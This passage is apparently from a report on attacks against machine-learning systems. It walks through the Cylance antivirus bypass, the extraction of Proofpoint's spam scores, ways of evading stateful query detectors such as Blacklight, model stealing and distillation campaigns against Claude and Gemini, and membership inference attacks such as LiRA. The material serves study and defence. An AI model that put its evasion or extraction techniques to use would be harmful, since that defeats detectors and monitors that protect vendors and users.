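But the product, including its model, ran on the researchers' own computer. They took the code apart, extracted the encrypted model file, and wrote a small program that used Cylance's software libraries to score any file. They learned that the engine turns each file into 7,000 features, many of which depend on the file's text strings. They also found a list of a few dozen program families that Cylance had apparently exempted from its normal verdicts. One entry was named after an online game, later revealed to be Rocket League. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the model to accept the game, and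 that the model might now be biased towards any file containing the game's strings.

So they bought the game, copied about 5 megabytes of strings out of it and pasted them onto the end of Mimikatz. The score went from −852 to 999, and the tool still ran, because text added to the end of a program doesn't affect what it does. They cut the addition to 60 kilobytes by decrypting the model's data and checking which of the strings it contained. Pasting this shorter text several times into each of 384 malicious files got 88.54% of them past the detector.

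Cylance's own tests found that the bypass worked 50% of the time, according to the CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The warning also gives a figure of about 85% from outside the company and doesn't explain the difference, but the Center considered the effort low at either rate. Cylance issued a patch within three days of the disclosure. The patch added checks for tampering, made the model detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The Center thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still be enough for attackers to evade the model, though it was reasoning largely from image recognition and knew of no public evidence about files.

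The researchers inferred a bias that made almost anything containing strings from one game look safe. "Inference attack" describes this only loosely. The scores came from the running product, but the researchers got the feature list, the exemptions and the string table by taking the software apart, which gave them something close to white-box access. "Evasion prepared by reverse engineering" would be more accurate. The name affects the choice of defence. The researchers scored files on their own machine, so Cylance had no server on which to limit or monitor queries, the defence that HiddenLayer's description suggests.

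Calling the case an "attack" could also mislead, because Vassilev and colleagues list it as a demonstration by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild. HiddenLayer's sentence about infecting every customer therefore describes what could have happened.

The Cylance entry in MITRE's otherwise careful *ATlAS* catalogue (2020) wrongly attributes the bypass to a secondary model that overrode the main one. Skylight Cyber considered imitating an exempted program, but dropped the idea because the comparison relied on thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. The researchers used the exemption list only to choose which game to buy, and the strings they took from that game changed the main model's score.

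### The Proofpoint scores

The Proofpoint case is much closer to inference from outside. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published the code that copied the scoring model. According to MITRE, they sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a small neural network to predict one of those scores, which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages.

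The copy let them look for influential words in private. Words that scored well included "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", and words that scored badly included "software", "99" and "unsub". They used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real system. The case's entry in MITRE's public catalogue of security flaws, *CVE-2019-20634*, describes the same steps of collecting scores, building a copy, extracting insights and crafting emails.

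Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this achieved. The company rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the copied score was an interim value which the product doesn't use directly to block spam, that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also have a newer engine that adapts to each recipient. A vendor has reason to play down a flaw, but the point about the interim score is fair. The published steps show that the emails scored better, but they don't show that a customer's full set of filters would have delivered them.

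The researchers inferred from the system's outputs which words raise or lower a score. "Inference attack" is a reasonable name for that stage, but it doesn't cover the copied model or the evasion that followed.

### Hiding the scores

Proofpoint's main recommendation was to reject mail to non-existent recipients before it reached another server. Otherwise that server could send back a bounce message with the scores still in its headers, and an outsider could collect scores without an account anywhere. Customers could also remove the score header. Proofpoint said this would not make the filter less effective.

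For a company in that position, hiding scores takes little effort and is worth doing. Rounding them also helps a little. In the hospital example, a change from 0.3500 to 0.3560 would appear as 0.35 to 0.36, and the manager would calculate a slope of 1.0 instead of 0.6. A change half as large wouldn't show. The manager could compensate by making bigger changes, but the estimate would be somewhat less precise.

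The label is harder to hide than the scores, because the user usually has to see it. A spammer with a test mailbox can tell whether a message arrived, and a malware writer can see whether the malware runs. Xu and colleagues note that commercial vision services and biometric systems often reveal only the final label already, and label-only attacks are designed for those systems. Label-only attacks have fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of images within 50 queries, so hiding scores now protects an image service less than it once did.

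### Detecting near-duplicate queries

Both ways of probing involve sending many slightly altered versions of one input. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed using this pattern to detect attacks, with a detector that keeps a history of past queries and looks for sequences that seem meant to produce an adversarial input. The paper also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade such a detector.

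*Blacklight* (2020) points out that the detector also cleared its history after each detection and caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could carry on. The paper proposes a replacement, also called Blacklight, which stores compact fingerprints of the images it receives and rejects any query whose fingerprint is too close to an earlier one. Rejecting the query instead of banning the account makes extra accounts much less useful. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) credits defences such as Blacklight with cutting the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

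An attacker could wait for the store of fingerprints to empty. Blacklight's developers estimated that, with a daily reset, the fastest successful attack would take about three years, or 1,100 days. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) repeats this figure. If the estimate assumes roughly one query a day, an attack that needs only 20 queries would finish in under three weeks.

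Attackers can also make their queries look less alike. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that tune the size and direction of each change so that no two queries are similar enough to be detected. Liu and colleagues used a simpler method, adding random noise to each step. Blacklight, run with its official settings for the same kind of images, detected none of their attacks. A stricter similarity threshold might catch more, but it would also reject more honest users, whose queries can be similar too. For example, a clinic that rescores a patient after one new blood test sends nearly the same row twice.

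Detectors tailored to one kind of input may do better. *MalProtect* (2023) tested query attacks on malware classifiers. When no defence checked the query history, the attack got past the classifiers more than 70% of the time on average. It still succeeded over 60% of the time in most cases against earlier history-based defences, but at most about 18% of the time against the paper's new one. The attack randomly chose which malware features to change, so an attacker who studied the new defence might well exceed 18%. A detector of this kind also needs to see the queries, so it can't protect software like Cylance's, which an attacker can install and test offline.

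## Copying a model through its answers

The researchers who copied one of Proofpoint's scores wanted to make their emails look safer, while the software company wants a copy of the hospital's classifier so that it doesn't have to pay for the original. Both infer things about a model from its answers, and at some point that inference becomes model theft. It is reasonable to call it theft once the attacker has something that can do the model's job, or has a working part of the model. Learning every constant in the classifier's formula would then count as theft, but learning only that it gives a lot of weight to age would not.

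### Files, parameters and behaviour

The most complete kind of model theft is copying the files that store a model's parameters, also called weights. A thief with those files can run an exact replica without having to infer anything about the model, but the files are hard to get to. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that thieves seeking high-tech secrets used to break into company networks, but that anyone with ordinary API access can now try to clone some of a model's abilities.

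A clone made this way usually matches only the model's behaviour. The software company's copy of the hospital classifier may have a different architecture and different parameters, and it will probably do worst on the kinds of patients the company didn't think to include in its made-up records. If the original is simple enough, the company can instead solve for the exact parameters. It could also extract just one fact about a model, such as the width of one layer in a neural network. A competitor might use that width to guess the model's size, but couldn't use it to score patients.

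Researchers don't always distinguish these results. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) says that model stealing aims to extract the target's parameters, but it describes the ideal result as a copy that agrees with the target nearly 100% of the time. Two models with quite different parameters can agree that often. The paper also classifies model stealing as an inference attack, while NIST classifies it as a privacy attack.

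### Solving for a small model's parameters

Suppose the hospital's classifier uses only two features: whether the patient was admitted in the past year (x₁) and whether the patient lives alone (x₂), each coded as 0 or 1. It is a logistic model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and squeezes the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = intercept + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

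The attacker knows the form of the model but not its three constants. The squeezing step is reversible, because z equals the log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). The attacker submits three patients' data and converts each score back to z.

| Patient (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

Both features are 0 for the first patient, so the intercept is −1. For the second, −1 + w₁ = 1, so w₁ is 2. For the third, −1 + w₂ = 0, so w₂ is 1. The attacker can check the result by predicting the score for a patient with both features and then querying the model once more. The log-odds should be −1 + 2 + 1 = 2, which gives a score of 0.881.

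A logistic model with 40 features has 41 constants, so 41 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. The clinic manager used the same number just to measure slopes around one patient. If the classifier had been logistic, the manager could have worked out the whole formula from those queries.

Rounding the scores helps less than one might expect. If the interface gave only one decimal place, the attacker would see 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and would calculate an intercept of −0.85 and weights of 1.69 and 0.85. These are all about 15% too small but in the right proportions, so with a threshold of 0.5 the copy would label every patient as the original does. This match is partly luck, and with other numbers rounding would usually shift the boundary a little. If the interface gave only labels at that threshold, the attacker couldn't tell this model from one with all three constants doubled, because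 both label every patient the same way.

This method doesn't work on large neural networks. Each layer's output goes through a non-linear step before reaching the next layer, so the log-odds are no longer a simple sum of unknown weights. A model with a billion parameters would also normally require at least a billion separate numbers from the interface, and rounding errors would build up from layer to layer. Even exact answers wouldn't identify a single set of weights, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every answer unchanged.

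### From prediction services to language models

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used equation-solving of this kind on models with a logistic output. They also devised a "path-finding" attack on decision trees, which work through a series of questions such as "Is the patient over 70?" Changing one entry at a time and watching for a jump in the output reveals the tree's questions and cutoffs. The researchers ran online attacks against BigML and Amazon, two commercial services that hosted customers' models. Confidence scores and the ability to submit incomplete inputs helped them.

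Returning less information, the most obvious defence, made copying less effective but did not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker who saw only labels could still train a copy on the answers to carefully chosen inputs, and that such attacks were potentially harmful.

Eight years later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of much larger models. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The internal list is much shorter than the vocabulary, which limits the combinations of scores the model can produce.

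For example, a very small model might have an internal list of only two numbers, a and b, and give its five tokens the scores a, b, a + b, a − b and 2a. A prompt that produces (1, 0) internally gives the scores (1, 0, 1, 1, 2), and one that produces (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1, 0). A third prompt, producing (3, 2), gives (3, 2, 5, 1, 6), which is three times the first list of scores plus twice the second. Every later answer will also be a mixture of the first two, so the attacker can tell that the layer is two numbers wide. In a model with a width of 1,024, once the attacker has 1,024 independent answers, every new one will be a mixture of those.

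Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of both OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

An attacker can recover the layer exactly only up to certain symmetries. For example, doubling the internal numbers and halving the layer's parameters would leave the scores unchanged. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the model's final normalisation step places its internal lists of numbers on a sphere, which leaves the attacker uncertain only about rotations and reflections. The paper also shows that the scores can reveal a narrow point one layer deeper.

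The attack infers a property of the model when it finds the width, and steals part of the model when it recovers the last layer, although that layer cannot generate text by itself. It needs the model's raw scores, or enough other output to calculate them, so withholding token probabilities makes it much harder.

### Distillation

Someone who wants a working language model can train one to imitate an existing model. In this process, called distillation, a developer sends questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on its answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Google sells tools for it.

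The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, which many models write out before they reply. Companies generally hide this reasoning or show users only a summary. Anthropic tested the effect of summarising, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site. A student trained on the full reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The gap suggests that summaries make copying less effective, but a competitor could still learn a fair amount from them.

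### The campaigns of 2026

On February 12, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that the attackers were trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Google attributed extraction attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world, not to government hackers.

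The same day, OpenAI sent a US congressional committee a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models. The Taipei Times (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's account, reported that OpenAI had detected new, disguised ways to get around its defences. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mostly targeted Claude's coding, tool use and reasoning, although DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write politically safe replies to sensitive questions.

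Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence sounds good, but Anthropic's statement doesn't include the records behind it, and Anthropic used the findings to argue for export controls it already supported.

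*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a later and larger accusation, Anthropic's June complaint about operators linked to Alibaba. The figure for Alibaba was 28 million responses in that complaint and over 151 million by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five companies over periods ranging from two weeks to three months, so the daily averages below divide each total by its stated period, counting May to July as 92 days.

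| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
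| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Training data from coding sessions |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals also mix different activities, so not every exchange is a stolen training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed the replies off as their own models' output, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these for training. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to assign each exchange to one company.

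Google's group says extraction doesn't typically put average users at risk. The forwarded requests are an exception because they contained names, email addresses, company data and live passwords. The customers had no reason to think this information would reach Anthropic.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They name six companies, including StepFun, and say these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence of that awareness. Some of the advisory also seems to come from the AI companies themselves. For example, it mentions MiniMax's 24-hour switch, which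 Anthropic had already described publicly.

The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and, TechRadar reported, said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. After the advisory, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

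These counts don't measure how much the student models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats that as the core question. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. In an April memo, as summarised by ASIS International, the White House more cautiously warned of products that appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", which leaves open the possibility that they are worse at other things.

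### Theft or a breach of terms

"Model theft" is a security term and doesn't settle whether the copying is legally theft. Google calls unauthorised distillation intellectual property theft. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls that "a somewhat loaded position" and notes that Google was reporting on threats to its own products.

The argument for calling this theft is that developing a leading model takes years of research and a great deal of computing, and a competitor who trains on its answers gets some of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to this kind of theft. The argument is stronger when the competitor copies the model's hidden reasoning, because the developer has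 withheld it and the competitor has to defeat a safeguard to get it.

On the other side, the developer still has its model and has often been paid for the answers. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or "just learning" if AI outputs aren't covered by copyright. The technique is also common. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and Interconnects notes that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini. Even people who want a firm response often describe the offence as a breach of contract. Yusuf Mahmood, in testimony to Congress, referred to distillation "attacks" but described them as violations of the companies' terms of service.

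The two sides are partly arguing about different acts. If the software company pays for 50,000 queries under its own name and trains a competing model in breach of the hospital's terms, "breach of contract" describes what it did fairly well. If it pays with stolen credit cards or uses another customer's stolen API key, it has committed fraud or theft, whatever it does with the answers. Anthropic alleges that the proxy services used by Chinese labs use both stolen cards and stolen keys. Much of the conduct in the 2026 campaigns would therefore be wrong even if distillation were legal, but that doesn't make every unauthorised student model stolen property.

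### Query monitoring, rate limits and restricted output

Anthropic says the sign of distillation is tens of thousands of variations on a request, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability. One such request, for example to analyse some data carefully and explain the reasoning, looks harmless on its own. Query monitoring looks for the overall pattern. The US agencies also suggest checking for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and for subscriptions used far more heavily than expected for their price.

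Some legitimate customers look much the same, such as a company that sends thousands of similar questions from a new account to test a model before buying it. According to 许, Anthropic's detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. If the errors were spread evenly across customers, a developer who sends 20,000 requests a day could expect up to 20 wrong blocks a day. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's error rate is below 0.1%, so the developer would pay for the wrongly blocked requests. Users who trigger other warning signs may have to verify their identity or lose their accounts.

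Rate limits cap how many queries an account can send. They would not stop someone from copying the 40-feature logistic model, which takes only 41 queries. They work better against distillation, but only if the copier has few accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which a limit might catch. But Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and if it spread them evenly over its network of 5,380 accounts, each sent fewer than six a day. A limit low enough to stop that would make the service useless to most paying customers.

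Providers can also restrict what each answer contains. The hospital could round its classifier's scores or return only labels, but this would tell doctors less. Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning and sends the full version to developers only in encrypted form. According to its help page *Preserved thinking*, copiers had found that they could expose the encrypted reasoning by changing earlier parts of a conversation, so the system now returns an error when an affected account does this.

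Ordinary developers also edit earlier messages, often to shorten a long conversation. They now have to change their software or let the system drop the reasoning, and dropping it can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces. Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, where it saw the most abuse, but it covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

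More troublingly, the agencies recommend secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers. The secrecy makes sense, because a copier who noticed would switch accounts. But SecureWorld warns that heavy users may now wonder whether their own answers are worse too. Customers may never notice that an answer is slightly worse, so they may not complain as they could about an error message.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure measures reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show how many final answers copiers still collect. Copiers could also move to another company's less protected model, a risk Anthropic acknowledges. Because copiers are paying customers, Anthropic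 gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning them away, and a company with less money might decide not to.

Martindale considers direct attacks easier to stop than purchases of conversations from third parties. According to Anthropic, for example, SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors. The users had accessed Claude through intermediaries that logged and sold the transcripts. It is hard to identify such conversations as distillation through monitoring, because real users asked the questions for ordinary purposes.

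## Inferring whether a record was in the training data

The employer wants to know whether one employee's record was among the 5,000 used to train the hospital's classifier. A company that copies the classifier has no particular interest in the patients whose records trained it.

Researchers usually describe membership inference as a game. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out roughly as follows, adapting an earlier version by Yeom and colleagues:

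1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set, and on tails a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, and may query the model and draw other records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

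An attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time. Records that were in the training data and records that were not come from the same population, so any higher accuracy must come from the model. A good deal of research on language models did not meet this same-population condition.

### A threshold on the loss

In the simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues analysed, the attacker infers that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a cut-off. The employer did this in the earlier example with 1,000 medical records.

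A version of the attack works even if the hospital returns only labels. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95% of its training patients and 80% of other patients. An attacker who calls every correctly labelled patient a member has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 80%. The advantage is 0.15, the gap between the two accuracies. Yeom and colleagues proved more generally that if the loss never exceeds some number B, an attacker who answers "non-member" with probability loss/B gains an advantage equal to the average overfitting gap divided by B.

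A test that wrongly flags 80% of people whose records were not in the training data can't reliably show that a particular person's record was. A stricter cut-off on the loss doesn't necessarily help, because the loss is also low for patients who are easy to classify, even if the classifier never saw their records.

### Shadow models

The attacker can't see the hospital's list of training patients, but can build imitations of the classifier and keep the lists for those. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, called these imitations shadow models. Their attack has five steps:

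1. Collect data resembling the target's training data. These can be real records from a similar population or made-up records based on published statistics. The attacker can also start from a random record and keep altering it until the target classifies it with high confidence.
2. Train several shadow models on different parts of this data, if possible with the same algorithm or commercial service that the target's owner used.
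3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it has never seen. Label the first set of answers "in" and the second "out".
4. Train an attack model, itself an ordinary classifier, to tell "in" answers from "out" answers. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class the target can predict.
5. Query the target with the record in question and give its answer to the attack model.

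They tested this on models that Google's and Amazon's prediction services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's. Guessing would score 50%. When they trained the shadow models on entirely made-up data, accuracy against Google's model was still 90%. They also attacked a model trained on Texas hospital stays to predict a patient's main procedure, and were right over 70% of the time. That model's predictions were correct for 66% of its training patients but only 51% of others.

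Many of the target models overfitted badly. One image classifier in the same experiments labelled only 20% of new images correctly, and few owners would deploy a model like that. However, *ML-Leaks* (2018) reports that the attack performs very similarly with only one shadow model, which makes it cheaper when a service charges for every query.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but attack B is practically useless, while attack A seriously violates the privacy of the 0.1% of users it identifies.

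The loss threshold has a similar problem in practice, as its most confident guesses are reliable only for non-members. On an image classifier that was 92% accurate on new images, the attack guessed membership correctly about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rates most likely to be members, its guesses were right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, its "non-member" guesses were always right.

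Another common summary, the AUC (area under the curve), has much the same weakness. It is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages over all false-positive rates, and half of that range is above 50%, where no sensible attacker would operate. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the share of members the attack finds at that rate.

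### The likelihood-ratio attack

Their own attack, LiRA, accounts for easy records by estimating how the model would treat a record if it had not trained on it. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of data, half of which include the record, and measures each model's confidence p in the record's correct label. The attacker then converts each p to log-odds, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), the same conversion that recovers the parameters of a small logistic model. Log-odds tend to follow a bell curve, unlike confidences and losses.

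The attacker now has two bell curves for the record: one with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in from the models that trained on it, and one with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out from the models that did not. The last step is to query the target once, convert its answer to φ_obs, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = p(φ_obs | μ_in, σ²_in) / p(φ_obs | μ_out, σ²_out)

If Λ is above a chosen cut-off, the attacker calls the record a member.

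Suppose the hospital's classifier is correct about two patients, with 95.3% confidence in each case. Both have a log-odds of 3, so a loss threshold can't separate them. One patient has a rare combination of conditions. Shadow models average 3 when trained with that record and 0 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Then Λ = e^(9/2), or about 90, so the classifier's output is about 90 times as likely if it trained on the record. The other patient is easy to classify, and the shadow models average 3.2 with the record and 3.0 without it, with the same standard deviation. Λ is then about 0.98, so the attacker learns almost nothing about whether the classifier trained on that record.

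Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no test can find more members at a given false-positive rate than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses one number from the model and assumes that number follows a bell curve. It still did far better than earlier attacks when tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

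| Attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| An earlier attack on unusual records only | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

The attack on unusual records has the worst average accuracy in the table but the second-best result at a low false-positive rate. LiRA's 27.6% was measured on a model that labelled all its training images correctly but only 60% of new ones, so a better-trained model might well leak less.

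LiRA used 256 shadow models here. Each took about six minutes to train, so training them all in sequence would take roughly a day, and the attacker can reuse them for every record. An "offline" version trains only models without the target records, so the attacker can prepare before knowing which records to test. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the standard one.

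*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is still widely regarded as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates. It also reports that the attack's success closely follows the ratio of the model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. The model's owner can calculate that ratio in minutes without training any shadow models.

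### When members are rare

In the game, a coin flip decides whether each candidate is a member, so about half of them are. Members are rarely that common among the records a real attacker tests. Suppose an attacker runs a test with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a million records, of which 1 in 1,000 is a member. The test flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 999 of the 999,000 non-members, so only about 5% of the 1,049 flagged records are members.

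In general, if a share π of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are right is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The same test is right 98% of the time if half the candidates are members, 85% if a tenth are, and 34% if a hundredth are. A flag from this test multiplies the odds of membership by 50 (5% divided by 0.1%), and what that is worth depends on the odds beforehand. An employer who tests every resident of a city will mostly accuse the wrong people. One who already knows that an employee attended the clinic in the right year starts with much better odds, and a flag could then be close to conclusive.

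### The dispute over language models

Language models ought to be harder to attack than the classifiers above. Developers train them on billions or trillions of tokens and usually make only about one pass over the data, so a single passage is unlikely to affect the model much. LiRA identified just 1.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate on a small language model, even though that model was trained for 20 passes over its data.

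Researchers nevertheless reported good results against much larger models, mostly with attacks that need no shadow models. One divides the loss on a passage by the passage's size after file compression, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for training data merely because it is easy to predict. Another, called Min-K%, scores a passage using only its least likely tokens, on the theory that text the model was trained on will contain fewer very unlikely tokens. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88 on book excerpts tested against OpenAI's GPT-3.

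The trouble came from how researchers had chosen the non-members. Outsiders didn't know what was in the training data, so they often used dates to separate members from non-members. WikiMIA, a test collection from 2023, took its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated after the start of 2023. The best published attack found 43.2% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. Without querying a language model, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found 52.3% by looking for dates in the text and 94.7% with a simple classifier that counted words.

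They did the same on seven other collections, including some whose creators had tried to prevent it. In one set of scientific papers, the non-members all came from March 2023. Labelling every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later as a member found 10.6% of members with no false positives. The best published attack found 5.9% at a 1% false-positive rate. Even papers from adjacent months differed, with those from March 2023 about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to one conference.

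Das and colleagues rightly conclude that such tests don't show whether the models leak. The models may still do so. Weak testing is also common. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, notes that one review of membership inference on language models cites 5.38 attack papers for every defence paper, and that many of the attack papers use weak evaluations.

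Attacks mostly did much worse in fairer tests. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) drew members and non-members from the training and test portions of the same dataset. Five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters stayed below an AUC of 0.6 on everything except computer code. The researchers also questioned what "non-member" means for text, because about a third of the seven-word sequences in an average Wikipedia test passage also appeared in the training data.

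Splitting a dataset this way has a flaw too, because removing test passages that duplicate training passages makes the two portions slightly different. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing a model partway through its training. The training data is in random order, so the text that comes just after that point differs from earlier text only in that the model hasn't seen it yet. Word-counting classifiers, which should do no better than chance on this split, scored about 0.5. None of the six published attacks did significantly better than that on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

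These attacks might fail because they are weak or because there is little to find. To tell which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 language models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, which let them run LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that had gone through their data once. The AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size: it was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million. Repetition had a larger effect, raising one model's AUC from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten, though at very low false-positive rates the later passes sometimes made the attack worse.

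Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Half of all the candidates were in the training data, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 had been in the training data, the same would have been true of less than 0.3% of the passages above the same cut-off.

| Source | Models | How members and non-members were kept comparable | Main result |
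|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million to 12 billion parameters | Training and test portions of one dataset | AUC below 0.6, but up to 0.72 on code |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion | Text before and after one point in training | Nothing significantly above chance |
| Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2 design, 10 million to 1 billion | Random halves of one dataset | AUC just under 0.7 after one pass |
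| Shi and colleagues | OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion | Matched on vocabulary and, where possible, quality and date | Best average AUC 0.68 |
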